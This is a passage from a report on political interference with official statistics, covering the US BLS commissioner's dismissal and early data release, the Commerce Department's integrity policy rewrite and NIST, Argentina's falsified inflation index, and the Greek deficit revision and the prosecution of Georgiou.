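Comparing two full weeks removes the regular differences between weekdays and weekends. The index rose sharply after the dismissal. The second step used earlier research on how such jumps affect the economy to estimate the lost output at roughly $20 billion. The economists put the benefit of preserving trust at about $25 for every dollar of the BLS's $704 million budget that year. (Dividing $20 billion by $704 million gives about 28, so the published figures involve some rounding.) According to EconoFact, the same paper estimates that the dismissal led to the loss of more than 30,000 jobs.

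The first step has the most obvious problem, because a simple comparison of the two weeks attributes all of the increase to McEntarfer's dismissal, when other things happened in the same period. Trump announced new tariffs late on Thursday 31 July, so most of the coverage fell in the second week. The weak jobs report came out on Friday morning, a few hours before the dismissal, and its revisions alone would have made people less sure about the economy. Adriana Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve, announced her resignation the same day, which gave Trump a seat to fill. Newspapers would have written about economic policy and uncertainty that week even if McEntarfer had kept her job.

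Some of this news may have lowered the index. Miran argued on the Friday that the tariff announcement had settled one source of uncertainty. But the jobs report and the resignation probably raised the index, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. A better test would use other weeks in which a bad jobs report and tariff news came together but no official lost their post.

The index also measures what journalists write. A president who accuses his own statisticians of fraud prompts many articles about policy and uncertainty, which raise the index whether or not any company delays building a factory. The second step assumes that this rise did as much harm as past rises of the same size. Some of those came with the financial crisis of 2008 or the pandemic, when businesses had many other reasons to cut back. The result can't be checked against actual output either, because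 $20 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of what the American economy produces in a year.

The $25 compares the cost of one event with a year's budget, so it also doesn't mean that another dollar for the BLS would return another $25. The budget was much the same before and after the dismissal, and keeping the commissioner would have cost nothing extra.

Bloom and colleagues call $20 billion a "back-of-the-envelope estimate", which is fair. Groshen, one of the four, once held McEntarfer's job, and McEntarfer commented on a draft. Two of the others work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, so the paper is at least not the work of one political camp. It gives good reason to think that attacks on a trusted figure have an economic cost, but the estimate is a weak guide to how large that cost was.

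### The President publishes the jobs figures early

The next breach concerned early access. At 8.20pm on Thursday 8 January 2026, Trump posted a graph of changes in private and government employment since January 2025. Its totals included the December figures, which the BLS was not due to publish until 8.30 the next morning. Few people noticed until Bharat Kumar, an economist at a financial firm, matched the graph to the official release.

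White House economic officials receive the jobs report on the Thursday afternoon before its release, according to CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data before its official release on Friday*. They sign confidentiality agreements and write a summary for the President. Directive 3 bars executive branch officials from disclosing or discussing the figures early, and Trump posted some of them twelve hours before the release.

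Trump told reporters, "When people give me things, I post them." A White House official called the disclosure inadvertent and said the White House was reviewing its procedures (Roytburg, 2026, *White House says it’s ‘reviewing protocols’ after Trump seemingly violated federal policy*). Groshen told CBS News that early disclosure can bring fines and even jail, but that earlier offenders had usually received only light punishment. There was no public sign of a penalty this time. It's doubtful whether an instruction from the President's own budget office can bind the President, and nobody tested this.

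The post did little harm. Markets showed no obvious reaction, partly because the graph left out the unemployment rate. Large revisions to earlier months also made it hard to work out what had happened in December alone. But the rule failed where it matters most. When Tony Blair hinted at unemployment figures in 2006, Britain's National Statistician could complain to the head of the civil service, and one of her successors later ended early access to ONS figures altogether. The BLS can't end the President's early access, because Directive 3 guarantees it.

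### A new commissioner from inside the agency

Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the BLS, to replace McEntarfer. Trump withdrew the nomination at the end of September 2025 after some Republicans objected. The American Statistical Association thinks the heavy press coverage probably helped block Antoni, although it can only guess how much. Meanwhile, the deputy commissioner, William Wiatrowski, ran the agency, as he had for two years in Trump's first term.

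On 7 August 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 to 47, in a vote that also covered dozens of other nominees. Matsumoto is an expert on inflation who joined the BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Trump chose him. He told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the BLS would announce it in advance, along with the research behind it. Groshen welcomed him as the kind of commissioner the agency had had in the past.

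There is no evidence that anyone altered the figures before or after the dismissal. Bloom and colleagues point out that the administration has never produced any evidence for its accusation against McEntarfer. Under Wiatrowski, the BLS kept publishing unwelcome results, including monthly job losses and a jump in inflation during the war with Iran. Mutikani reported that a few hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, the BLS published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Staff who were altering figures to please the President would be very unlikely to have published those revisions that morning.

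This evidence is better at ruling out crude falsification than small changes of emphasis. A frightened statistician might choose the more flattering of two defensible methods, and the published totals wouldn't reveal it. The annual check against insurance records limits how far a jobs figure can drift this way, but many other statistics have no such check.

The BLS has failed to publish some figures for more ordinary reasons. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 stopped it from collecting the household survey for October, so for the first time it could not publish a monthly unemployment rate. It also did not publish monthly inflation rates for October and November. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and most of the jobs it has since advertised are entry-level.

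The career staff could also become easier to dismiss. The administration plans to move an estimated 50,000 federal employees who work on policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, with weaker job protection. Groshen fears that the administration will include statisticians, in the mistaken belief that people whose figures affect policy make policy. Matsumoto can keep his promise to leave decisions on method to career staff, but their approval means much less if a superior can dismiss them for withholding it.

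### Commerce rewrites its scientific integrity policy

The Department of Commerce signed its scientific integrity policy of January 2025 days before Trump's second inauguration. The replacement of 19 August 2026 dropped more than the promise not to suppress, delay or alter findings for political purposes. NPR compared the two texts and found that the department had also removed:

- a ban on interfering in data collection, statistical analysis and other scientific work against accepted methods or without scientific justification
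- a commitment to independent review of facilities and methods where appropriate
- the description of protection from inappropriate influence as one of the "hallmarks" of scientific integrity

The old policy explicitly prohibited suppressing a report for political reasons. The new text still defines scientific integrity as honesty, objectivity and transparency, and forbids violations of it, but a scientist would now have to argue that such suppression is a violation, for example because it isn't transparent.

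The change began in May 2025, when Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order that set new principles for federal research. Until agencies had written new integrity policies, they were to follow those from the end of his first term, as they existed on 19 January 2021. The Department of the Interior, for instance, went back to a 2014 policy, according to the USGS's *2024 National Tribal Consultation DOI Scientific Integrity Policy*.

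In August 2025, the Department of Commerce told the White House in its *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) that it had paused its January policy throughout the department. The plan highlighted the policy's requirement for an integrity officer in each bureau and its rules on diversity in hiring scientists and producing data, but didn't mention its ban on political interference. The department expected to have a replacement by the end of 2025, but took almost eight months longer. By the time the new text removed the January protections, staff had been without them for at least a year. The revision still matters, because the department could have dropped the diversity rules and kept the ban.

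On 18 August 2026, the day before the new policy took effect, the Census Bureau published a report with claims about voting by noncitizens. The report named no author and came from a team with ties to a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. Robert Santos, who led the bureau under Biden, told NPR that no career experts had taken part. He called the report "an external partisan document" and thought the department might have changed the policy to fit what it had just done.

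Santos may be right, but the only evidence for his explanation is the dates. The Department of Commerce had been promising a new policy for a year. Its *Updates* (2026), the official list of changed orders, records a separate order on "gold standard science" that took effect on the same day. The list also shows that the department removed many old orders that year, including one on planning statistical surveys and others on unrelated subjects such as vending stands. The Census report is troubling whatever the reason for the new policy. Most protections for statistics are meant to stop a government from hiding or changing what its experts have found. By Santos's account, political appointees used a trusted agency's name to publish something its experts had not produced, and a rule against suppressing findings would not have prevented that.

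Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, told NPR that the revision "eliminates the guardrails" against political interference in the department's statistics and science. Her warning, like Wolfers's, applies more to NIST than to the department's two statistical agencies, which the Trust Regulation still covers.

### How the change affects NIST

The new policy covers NIST and the AI testing centre inside it. The Department of Commerce applies the order to all of its bureaus and offices, including career staff, political appointees and contractors. The department's 2025 plan also lists four bureaus whose main work is producing scientific information: NIST, the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

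NIST has had its own policy since 2013, and the March 2024 version was stronger than anything in the department's new order. *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) defined political interference and banned it from the design, conduct and reporting of research. It forbade officials, including press officers, from asking scientists to present findings in a way that might make them less objective. It also banned censorship and unreasonable delay when managers cleared work for publication. Leaders could set research priorities, but could not use that power to suppress findings that might affect "individual, corporate or other interests". This restriction is especially relevant to AI testing, because an evaluation can damage a named company.

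It is unclear whether the 2024 text still applies. The executive order of May 2025 sent agencies back to their January 2021 policies, and NIST said that summer that it was rewriting its rules to match the new principles. The department's August 2026 order lets bureaus keep their policies only if these don't conflict with it. A stricter ban on interference need not conflict with a policy that doesn't cover interference, but the department's integrity officer decides whether there is a conflict.

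The same doubt affects who investigates complaints. If NIST still has a valid procedure, it investigates them itself and sends the department a confidential summary twice a year. If it doesn't, complaints go to the department's integrity officer, who has 14 days to decide whether to investigate. For an investigation, the officer picks a committee of five employees, including a lawyer and three subject experts. The committee has 120 days to investigate and another 30 to report, and the officer then makes the final decision. Complaints about people who work directly under the secretary or deputy secretary go to the inspector general instead.

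The department also asks complainants to identify acts of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so its procedure is hard to use against a superior who has only withheld a report.

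## Argentina: falsified inflation figures, 2007 to 2015

Argentina's government falsified its inflation figures for almost nine years. Nobody has shown that the British or American government did the same in the disputes described so far. The figures came from INDEC, the national statistics institute, whose consumer price index (CPI) tracks what households pay for a typical basket of goods and services. Wage deals and many government bonds depended on the index (MercoPress, *Kirchner claims there's a plot to hike inflation indexes*, 2007). Inflation had reached 12.3 per cent in 2005, and the government spent 2006 trying to contain it with price controls and public boycotts of shops. Officials also began to pressure the people who measured it.

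### How the government took over the price index

In February 2006, Guillermo Moreno, the official in charge of domestic trade, tried to get individual price records that the law kept confidential (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics*, 2016). The government also asked which shops INDEC's price collectors visited. With that list, officials could have pressed those shops to hold prices down, which would have lowered measured inflation even as prices rose elsewhere.

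The government also wanted changes in method that would have lowered measured inflation without anyone altering a number. One, automatic substitution, would have reduced the weight of items whose prices were rising fastest. Another would have required INDEC to record the official price of a controlled product even when the shop had none to sell.

INDEC's senior staff refused to hand over the list of shops. In January 2007, Moreno's assistant, Beatriz Paglieri, arrived at INDEC, supposedly for a month, to check the latest estimates. She stopped publication of the index for greater Buenos Aires, and the government suspended Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the prices department. In February the government formally took control of INDEC, dismissed Bevacqua and gave Paglieri her job. Measured monthly inflation fell from 1.1 per cent in January to 0.4 per cent in February.

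Some of the early changes looked like ordinary technical choices. According to La Nación's *Acusan al Gobierno de manipular datos del Indec*, keeping an existing private health plan cost 20 per cent more, but INDEC counted only the 2 per cent rise for plans that charged extra per visit. One critic told the newspaper that INDEC had also replaced a sample of leisure prices with official ones, against its own rules and without announcing it. INDEC then stopped publishing several detailed price series and referred to "methodological changes" that it never disclosed, so outsiders could no longer retrace the calculation.

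Argentina's official inflation rate for 2007 was 8.5 per cent, while private estimates ranged from 17 to 22 per cent, according to MercoPress' *The inflation data no one understands* (2008). In January 2008, dismissed staff announced their own figures outside INDEC's building. One of them said that a gang of thirty thugs had bullied them (MercoPress, 2008).

Some provincial statistical offices calculated their own inflation rates, which was also a problem for the government. INDEC altered Mendoza province's rate before publishing it in September 2007, and in May 2008 it dropped a national index that used data from seven provinces. By about 2012, seven provinces had announced that they would stop publishing their own estimates.

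The government targeted private economists last. In February 2011, Moreno asked consultants to hand over their methods, and most refused. The government fined some of them 500,000 pesos each under a law against misleading advertising. GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* quotes letters claiming that the firms' supposed errors could confuse consumers and merchants about prices. Bevacqua, who was by then producing her own index, received one. A judge rejected the fines in May, but in September the government threatened the consultants with criminal prosecution. Opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, got around this by publishing a monthly average of the private estimates under their own names.

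### A price index built from supermarket websites

One rival index was out of the government's reach because the economist Alberto Cavallo produced it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo 2013), he used software to record the price of every product on sale on the website of the largest supermarket in each of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. The software collected prices every day from October 2007 to March 2011. The stores sold an average of about 20,750 products each.

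He turned the prices into an index in three steps:

1. Daily change in a category = geometric mean of (today's price ÷ yesterday's price) for every product in it
2. Category index = all the daily changes so far, multiplied together
3. Supermarket index = average of the category indexes, weighted as in the official CPI

If a category held two kinds of milk, and the price of one rose by 10 per cent while the other stayed the same, the category's index would rise by √(1.10 × 1.00) − 1, or about 4.9 per cent. Venezuela's products didn't fit the official categories, so he averaged all their price changes without weights. He then compared each result with the official index for the same kinds of goods, which excluded rents.

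In Chile, annual inflation averaged 3.00 per cent online and 3.19 per cent in the official figures. In Venezuela, the averages were 27.43 and 29.38 per cent. The two measures also matched closely in Brazil and Colombia. In Argentina, however, annual inflation averaged 20.14 per cent online and 8.38 per cent in the official figures. The other four countries make this comparison persuasive, because if prices on supermarket websites tended to overstate inflation, they should have done so in Chile as well.

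Cavallo tested several innocent explanations for the gap. An index from a second Argentine supermarket, a small online shop for richer customers, also rose much faster than the official one. So did an index of the 597 products that had ever been under price controls. He also priced the 45 items in the basic food basket that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty. By March 2011 the basket's price had risen by 91 per cent online and by 31 per cent according to INDEC. When farmers blocked roads in March 2008 and caused severe food shortages, the online price of the basket jumped but the official price hardly moved.

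The official inflation rate rose and fell with the online rate but was much lower. Cavallo could reproduce the official series quite well by taking a third of online inflation. He suspected that somebody was reducing the total at the end of the calculation, when only a few people would see the change. That fits the data, but outside price data can't show who changed what, and the early changes in method must have lowered the figures too.

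The index covers goods that make up less than half of the Argentine CPI, and its main version relies on one supermarket chain. Cavallo also had a stake in the method, since his project led to PriceStats, a company that produces inflation figures from online prices. But the index gave similar results to Bevacqua's, which followed INDEC's old methods, and to another that combined the figures of nine provinces. On average, the unofficial rates were about 10 percentage points above the official one.

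### How the gap adds up

A gap like this grows quickly because each year's inflation applies to prices that have already risen. After *n* years at a yearly inflation rate *r*, something that cost 100 pesos costs 100 × (1 + *r*)ⁿ. Applying Cavallo's two average rates for four years gives:

- at the online rate, 100 × 1.2014⁴ = 208 pesos
- at the official rate, 100 × 1.0838⁴ = 138 pesos

A worker whose pay followed the official index would earn 138 pesos for every 100 earned at the start, but would need 208 to buy the same groceries. The worker would lose about a third of their purchasing power, even under a contract that promised full protection against inflation. After eight years at the same rates, the loss would be 56 per cent.

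The false index also distorted other statistics, including the poverty rate. INDEC put poverty at 9.9 per cent in early 2011. When Cavallo used inflation measured from online prices to adjust the cost of the basket of goods that sets the poverty line, the rate came to 25.9 per cent. He still had to take people's incomes from INDEC's survey, which nobody outside the institute had the means to repeat. In April 2014 the government announced that it would stop publishing the poverty rate.

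Outsiders could expose the false inflation rate because anyone can look up a price. They can't check most official figures this way, or the results of tests run on AI models before release. Exposure also didn't stop the falsification. *The Economist* replaced the official figures with those of PriceStats in February 2012, but the government kept publishing its own until it lost power in December 2015.

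### How households used figures they distrusted

Argentines easily recognized that the official rate was false. A university in Buenos Aires had surveyed households about expected inflation since August 2006, and soon after the takeover their answers moved away from the official figures and towards the private ones. The survey did not show whether people ignored the official rate or adjusted it to account for the falsification. Cavallo and colleagues tested this in December 2012 with an online survey of 3,138 people.

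They started from a model of how a sensible person would treat a source with a known bias:

new belief = (1 − *a* − *b*) × old belief + *a* × private figure + *b* × (official figure − expected bias)

The weights *a* and *b* depend on how precise the person thinks each source is. Someone who expects the government to understate inflation by 10 points (an expected bias of −10) reads an official figure of 10 per cent as 20 per cent. They should therefore react to an official figure roughly as they would to a private figure 10 points higher.

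Most participants received one message, which gave the past year's inflation as about 10, 20 or 30 per cent and attributed it either to an INDEC indicator or to private analysts. All six messages had some basis in published figures. INDEC's CPI showed about 10 per cent, its broader measure of prices across the economy about 20, and its wage figures about 30. Participants then said what they thought inflation had really been. The average answers, in per cent, were:

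| Inflation rate in the message | From an official source | From a private source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 28.6 | 26.4 |
| 20 per cent | 33.6 | 28.9 |
| 30 per cent | 42.1 | 34.8 |

People who received no message answered 28.3 per cent on average. A message giving an official figure of 10 per cent had almost the same effect as one giving a private estimate of 20 per cent, and an official figure of 20 per cent had a similar effect to a private estimate of 30 per cent. People were therefore using the official figure, but first adding roughly the amount by which they thought it was too low.

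The economist Stefan Nagel, commenting on the paper, objected that participants didn't know which official indicator they were seeing. Most participants probably assumed it was the CPI, and the results make sense only if they did. Someone who thought 30 per cent referred to wages might have answered differently. Cavallo and colleagues also warn that, in similar experiments, only about half of the reaction reflected real learning. The rest came from effects such as anchoring on the number just shown. The participants were much better educated than the average Argentine, and far fewer had voted for the president. Reweighting the answers to match the population gave similar results, but people who join online surveys may still follow the news more closely than others.

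The government also tried to change people's beliefs about inflation by controlling prices. In 2013 it froze the prices of hundreds of prominent supermarket products. The economists stopped shoppers outside four supermarket branches, scanned their receipts, and asked what the same items had cost a year earlier. Controlled products had gone up by 1.9 per cent on average and the others by 21.7 per cent, yet shoppers remembered about the same increase for both. The controls therefore did little to improve the government's reputation on inflation. The result also suggests that when people corrected for the false official figures, they relied less on their own memory of prices than on the private figures in the news.

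That limits how far the finding applies. Argentines knew that the official rate was too low, the gap stayed near 10 points for years, and they had other figures to compare it with. If a government distorted a result only now and then, or if nobody else measured the same thing, people would not know how much to adjust the figure and could only trust it or ignore it.

### Bonds, the IMF and a London court

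Households could correct for the falsification by adding 10 points to official inflation, but payments on inflation-linked bonds depended on the rate INDEC published. The government saved money on these bonds at first, but its own pension funds held most of them, so the savings were largely at its own expense. Investors noticed the falsification, and the bonds quickly lost value. New borrowing became more expensive, and in 2008 the government paid 15 per cent interest on debt sold to Venezuela. Cavallo and colleagues also link the falsification to falling bank deposits and to an outflow of money that led to currency controls in 2011. The financial crisis of 2008 and the government's loose monetary policy make it hard to say how much of this was due to false statistics.

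The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires its members to report accurate data. In 2011 it told Argentina to correct its inflation and GDP figures. It thought INDEC was overstating GDP, partly because private estimates were much lower. Statisticians calculate real growth by removing price rises from the growth in spending, so if they understate inflation, they overstate growth. On 1 February 2013, after Argentina had missed several deadlines, the IMF formally censured the country and warned that it could lose access to IMF loans.

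The threat had some effect. INDEC introduced a new price index in early 2014, and Reuters' *ARGENTINA* (2014) reported that its first result was a monthly rise of 3.7 per cent. The new figures roughly matched the private estimates for a few months, then fell below them again. The IMF lifted the censure in November 2016, under Argentina's next government.

INDEC also recalculated GDP in March 2014, using 2004 prices instead of 1993 prices, as the IMF had demanded. This led to a very expensive lawsuit. When Argentina restructured its debt in 2005 and 2010, it had issued securities that paid investors extra in any year when the size of the economy and its growth rate both exceeded levels set in the contract. For 2013, growth had to exceed 3.22 per cent. Measured in 2004 prices, the economy had grown by 2.93 per cent, so Argentina paid nothing, although it had set money aside for a payment while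 it was still using 1993 prices.

The contract did allow for a change of base year. Argentina had to multiply the path for each year by this fraction:

real GDP that year in the new prices ÷ real GDP that year in 1993 prices

Argentina used the fraction for 2012 in every later year, so the path's growth in 2013 stayed at 3.22 per cent. The investors wanted a separate fraction for each year. Growth in the new prices would then appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out, so the test would be whether growth in 1993 prices exceeded 3.22 per cent.

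In *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, Picken (2023) agreed with the investors about the wording. His High Court ruling in London awarded holders of the securities 1.33 billion euros plus interest (39 Essex Chambers, *Commercial Court rules in favour of holders of GDP-linked securities*, 2023). The bill was 1.56 billion euros by the time Argentina lost its appeal (Reuters, *Argentina loses appeal to overturn $1.7 bln bill in UK securities case*, 2024). The ruling was final by June 2026, but talks about it had not yet resumed (Maza, *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente*, 2026).

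The investors had also accused Argentina of producing the 2014 figures in bad faith, but Picken expressly declined to rule on that, so the judgment was not a penalty for falsified statistics. Cavallo and colleagues believe that the government falsified GDP figures, partly to avoid paying on these securities. In earlier years, though, the falsification may have cost Argentina money, because overstated growth made payments more likely. Argentina had paid about $10 billion on the securities before the dispute.

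### Rebuilding INDEC and a new dispute in 2026

Mauricio Macri, an opposition politician, became president in December 2015. He put Jorge Todesca in charge of INDEC, and Bevacqua returned as technical director. Todesca compared the institute to "scorched earth" and suspended the CPI. In January 2016, Bevacqua said that a new one would take eight months. Todesca asked her to resign that February, before it was finished, according to El Cronista's *El Gobierno despidió a Bevacqua del Indec*. Inflación Verdadera, the website where Cavallo had published his figures, stopped producing an index for Argentina in February 2018.

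The rebuilt CPI still used a basket of goods from 2004. INDEC prepared a new basket, based on a household survey from 2017 and 2018, that gave more weight to services and transport. It planned to introduce the new basket on 10 February 2026, but its head, Marco Lavagna, resigned on 2 February. According to MercoPress (2026), Economy Minister Luis Caputo said within hours that the change would have to wait until inflation had come down for good, and he set no new date.

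*Tension over inflationary data casts shadow over Argentine financial market* (Otaola, 2026) reported that Lavagna said only that it was time for new projects. Caputo said that he and President Javier Milei had always wanted to wait, while Lavagna had wanted to introduce the index on schedule. Caputo denied any interference and argued that the new basket made virtually no difference. He also said that a change then could have led people to suspect manipulation, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina shelves inflation revamp after statistics chief quits*.

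That last argument is weak, because INDEC had announced the date months earlier, and making a planned change on schedule looks much less suspicious than cancelling it a week before. The new basket's effect on inflation is disputed. Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index* reported an estimate by a think tank, the Center of Argentine Political Economy, that the new basket would have added 11 per cent to inflation since December 2023. Caputo responded to similar claims by saying that the new index gave a rate for January a tenth of a point lower than the old one. He was citing what Lavagna and his successor, Pedro Lines, had told him, according to El Cronista's *Polémica por la inflación del INDEC* (2026). This showed that Caputo knew something about the January result before its release.

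None of this amounts to falsification, since INDEC kept publishing an index by a known method, and Caputo may be right that the new basket would have changed little that month. But a minister overruled the statisticians on which method to use and when, and he did so because of the direction inflation was moving. Argentine deputies formally asked the government whether the President and the economy minister would decide when to adopt the new basket (Cámara de Diputados, 2026), though by Caputo's own account the two had already decided.

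## Greece: the prosecution of a chief statistician

Greece misreported its public finances for years, and its prosecutors later pursued the statistician who corrected the figures. The dispute was about the government deficit, the amount by which a year's public spending exceeds revenue, measured as a share of GDP. Under European Union rules, a deficit above 3 per cent is excessive. Argentines could check their official inflation rate against shop prices, but nobody can work out a deficit without the government's accounts. Other EU countries therefore relied on Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, to examine the Greek figures.

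### How the 2009 deficit grew from 3.7 to 15.4 per cent

In October 2009, a newly elected Socialist government raised its forecast for that year's deficit from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent of GDP. EU finance ministers asked the European Commission to investigate. The Commission found "deliberate misreporting of figures by the Greek authorities in 2009", according to EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics* (2010). According to an annex to the Commission's report, *Methodological issues* (2010), most countries' budget balance for the previous year hardly changes between the spring and autumn reports to Eurostat, but in Greece even the content of individual items changed. Greek institutions also gave Eurostat's staff contradictory answers when they visited in November 2009.

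Misreporting explains only part of the jump. The 3.7 per cent was a forecast, and the government then spent more and collected less than it had planned. The Council of the European Union (2010) noted that public wages alone had exceeded their target by about 0.7 per cent of GDP and that Greece had carried out only part of the savings it announced in June 2009.

| Date | Deficit for 2009, per cent of GDP | Origin of the figure |
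|---|---|---|
| Before October 2009 | 3.7 | Earlier forecast |
| October 2009 | 12.5 | New government's forecast |
| January 2010 | 12.75 | Greece's updated budget plan |
| April 2010 | 13.6 | Figure for the completed year, which Eurostat still doubted |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | Revised figure, which Eurostat accepted |

The last figure came from ELSTAT, the agency that replaced Greece's discredited statistics service in 2010. Its first president, Andreas Georgiou, was a Greek economist from the IMF. He took office on 2 August 2010 and sent the revised figures to Eurostat on 10 November.

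As part of this revision, ELSTAT added several loss-making state-owned companies that Greece had left out of the government accounts. Under European accounting rules, a state-owned company generally counts as part of the government if its sales cover less than half of its costs. Suppose a state railway costs 100 million euros a year to run, sells tickets worth 30 million and borrows the rest. The 70 million appears in the government deficit only if statisticians treat the railway as part of the government.

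The reported government debt had also been too low. In April 2010, an EU official said that the figures still left out currency swaps, arranged by Goldman Sachs, that had concealed some of the borrowing (ForexLive, 2010). The November revision added the swaps to the debt, which reached 126.8 per cent of GDP.

Most of the increase in the reported deficit came before Georgiou took office. The figure rose by 11.7 percentage points between the first estimate and the last, and 9.9 of those points, or about 85 per cent, had been published by April 2010.

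### How Eurostat checks a national figure

EU governments report their deficits and debts to Eurostat twice a year. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the work concentrates on what explains the deficit and the change in debt. The two should fit together roughly like this:

change in debt = deficit + borrowing for other purposes + changes in the value of existing debt

If a government reports a deficit of 6 billion euros but its debt has grown by 10 billion, it has to explain the other 4 billion. It might have borrowed to buy shares in a bank, or a fall in the euro might have raised the euro value of its dollar debts. If it cannot explain the difference, some spending is probably missing from the deficit.

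Eurostat can amend a country's figures itself, as it did in October 2010 with Britain's deficits for 2006 to 2009. It can also express a reservation, a formal public statement that it doubts the quality of a country's data. It did this for Greece in October 2009 because of "significant uncertainties" over the figures. According to an EU Council decision, the Greek figures therefore remained unvalidated and open to further revision.

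Eurostat issued another reservation about Greek figures in April 2010. That October it published no Greek figures, because it was still checking the underlying public accounts with ELSTAT and the Greek Court of Auditors (Eurostat, 2010). It published them on 15 November without a reservation. A Commission spokesperson said this was the first time in five or six years that Greek figures had come without a "yes, but", according to Agence Europe's *First “reliable” Greek statistics in five years* (2010).

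Greece began to report accurately in 2010 because Eurostat had new powers to audit the accounts behind the totals, and the national statistics agency was willing to correct them. Years of public doubt had not been enough. An outside checker of AI evaluations would need similar access to the test records and the model, since scores depend heavily on how testers draw out the model's abilities.

### The charge of inflating the deficit

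Georgiou's legal troubles began in September 2011. Some ELSTAT employees accused him and other officials of inflating the 2009 deficit, as did Zoi Georganta, an academic who had sat on the agency's board. According to Greek Reporter, she said he had worked with Eurostat to misrepresent the deficit and make it easier to take decisions on Greece's bailout. The Economist's *Significant figure* put the alleged damage at 171 billion euros.

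The suspicion had some basis. The IMF was one of Greece's lenders, and Georgiou still held a post there when he took over ELSTAT. The 2009 deficit was also the starting point for the cuts that the lenders required, so a higher figure could make them deeper.

The claim that he caused the bailout is false, because the EU and the IMF agreed to lend Greece 110 billion euros in May 2010, three months before he took office. The published deficit at the time of the agreement was 13.6 per cent of GDP.

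The claim that his revision brought harsher austerity is harder to dismiss. The lenders wanted Greece to reduce its deficit to 8.1 per cent of GDP in 2010. That meant a cut of 5.5 points from the earlier figure of 13.6 per cent, but 7.3 points from the revised figure of 15.4 per cent. The government expected to cut the deficit by six points, to 9.4 per cent, and miss the target rather than try to make up the whole difference that year (investingLive, 2010). The deficit turned out to be 10.5 per cent.

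The effect could have been larger in later years. Greece had promised to end its excessive deficit by 2014, and the revision increased the cut needed to reach the 3 per cent limit from 10.6 percentage points to 12.4. Greeks may therefore have faced some spending cuts or tax rises that the lenders would not have demanded under the old figure. That would not make the new figure false. Somebody has to cover a state railway's losses whether or not statisticians count them in the deficit.

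Eurostat's findings support Georgiou on that point. The Eurogroup (2010), the finance ministers of the euro countries, noted that Eurostat had validated the figures and called the method "fully in line with European standards". Eurostat's next release, in April 2011, left the 2009 deficit at 15.4 per cent (Central Banking's *Greece deficit revision sparks default concerns from analysts*).

Eurostat's approval could not persuade people who thought Eurostat was part of the plot. The Greek Court of Auditors' part in checking the source accounts is stronger evidence, although it doesn't settle whether ELSTAT classified each company correctly. The behaviour of later Greek governments is stronger evidence still. In a December 2014 speech, the opposition leader Alexis Tsipras asked why ELSTAT had inflated the deficit (Xafa, *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*,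 2025). He became prime minister the next month, so he had a motive to discredit the figures and access to the accounts. Yet in 2017 his finance minister, Euclid Tsakalotos, said nobody disputed the quality of the statistics, "and definitely not" the government (Protothema, 2017).

Xafa, a former member of the IMF's executive board and a supporter of Georgiou, thinks the accusation suited both of the main governing parties of those years, because the politicians who ran up the deficit would be less to blame if a statistician had invented part of it. This is her opinion of their motives, but it would explain why the case continued after the government had stopped questioning the data.

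The judges deciding whether to try Georgiou on this charge cleared him in 2015, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision. They cleared him again, with one judge dissenting, and the Supreme Court annulled that decision too, at the request of its prosecutor. In September 2018, another prosecutor recommended a trial for false certification, a felony (in.gr, *Third trial possible for former Hellenic Statistical Authority chief Georgiou*, 2018). A council of appeal judges cleared him for the third time on 28 February 2019 (American Statistical Association, *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou*, 2021), and that decision stood.

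Support from abroad may have made things harder for him in Greece. When the European Commission defended him in August 2016, Greek government sources complained that it wanted to "protect its man" (Protothema's *EC blatant intervention over former ELSTAT head causes political turmoil in Greece*, 2016). Eurostat could vouch for the figures but had no power to stop a prosecution, and each statement in his favour gave his accusers another reason to say that he worked for the creditors.

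### The conviction for not asking the board

Prosecutors also brought a separate case for breach of duty. The European Court of Human Rights lists the three charges in *Case of Georgiou v. Greece* (2023):

- He had kept his position at the IMF when he was supposed to work only for ELSTAT.
- He had not convened ELSTAT's seven-member board between November 2010 and September 2011.
- He had released the 2009 deficit figures without showing them to the board first or asking for its consent.

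An Athens court acquitted him of all three in December 2016. The prosecutor appealed, and on 1 August 2017 the Athens Court of Appeal convicted him of the third and gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence. It held that Greek law made ELSTAT as a body responsible for compiling and publishing statistics, and that Georgiou had made himself a "quasi-one-person executive organ" by going around the board. It did not find that the figures were wrong.

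Georgiou replied that the European Statistics Code of Practice gave him, as head of the office, "sole responsibility" for releases. He was right about the code, but this rule did not become EU law until 2015, the year he left ELSTAT. The Greek government later argued in Strasbourg that the meaning of "sole responsibility" would not have changed the outcome, whether or not the code was legally binding. There was a legal argument for the conviction, even if it punished him for following his field's professional standard.

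Greece's highest criminal court rejected his appeal in June 2018. He had asked it to refer any doubt about the code's meaning to the EU's Court of Justice, but its judgment did not mention the request. The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in March 2023 that this omission had violated his right to a fair hearing. The human rights court did not decide whether he was guilty or how to read the code. He had asked for no money because he wanted Greece to reopen the case, and the court awarded none.

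The Greek Supreme Court agreed to do so in 2025. At a hearing that September, its deputy prosecutor said that the appeal judges had misinterpreted the code and proposed that the court annul the conviction without a new trial. On 14 September 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported that the court had annulled the conviction.

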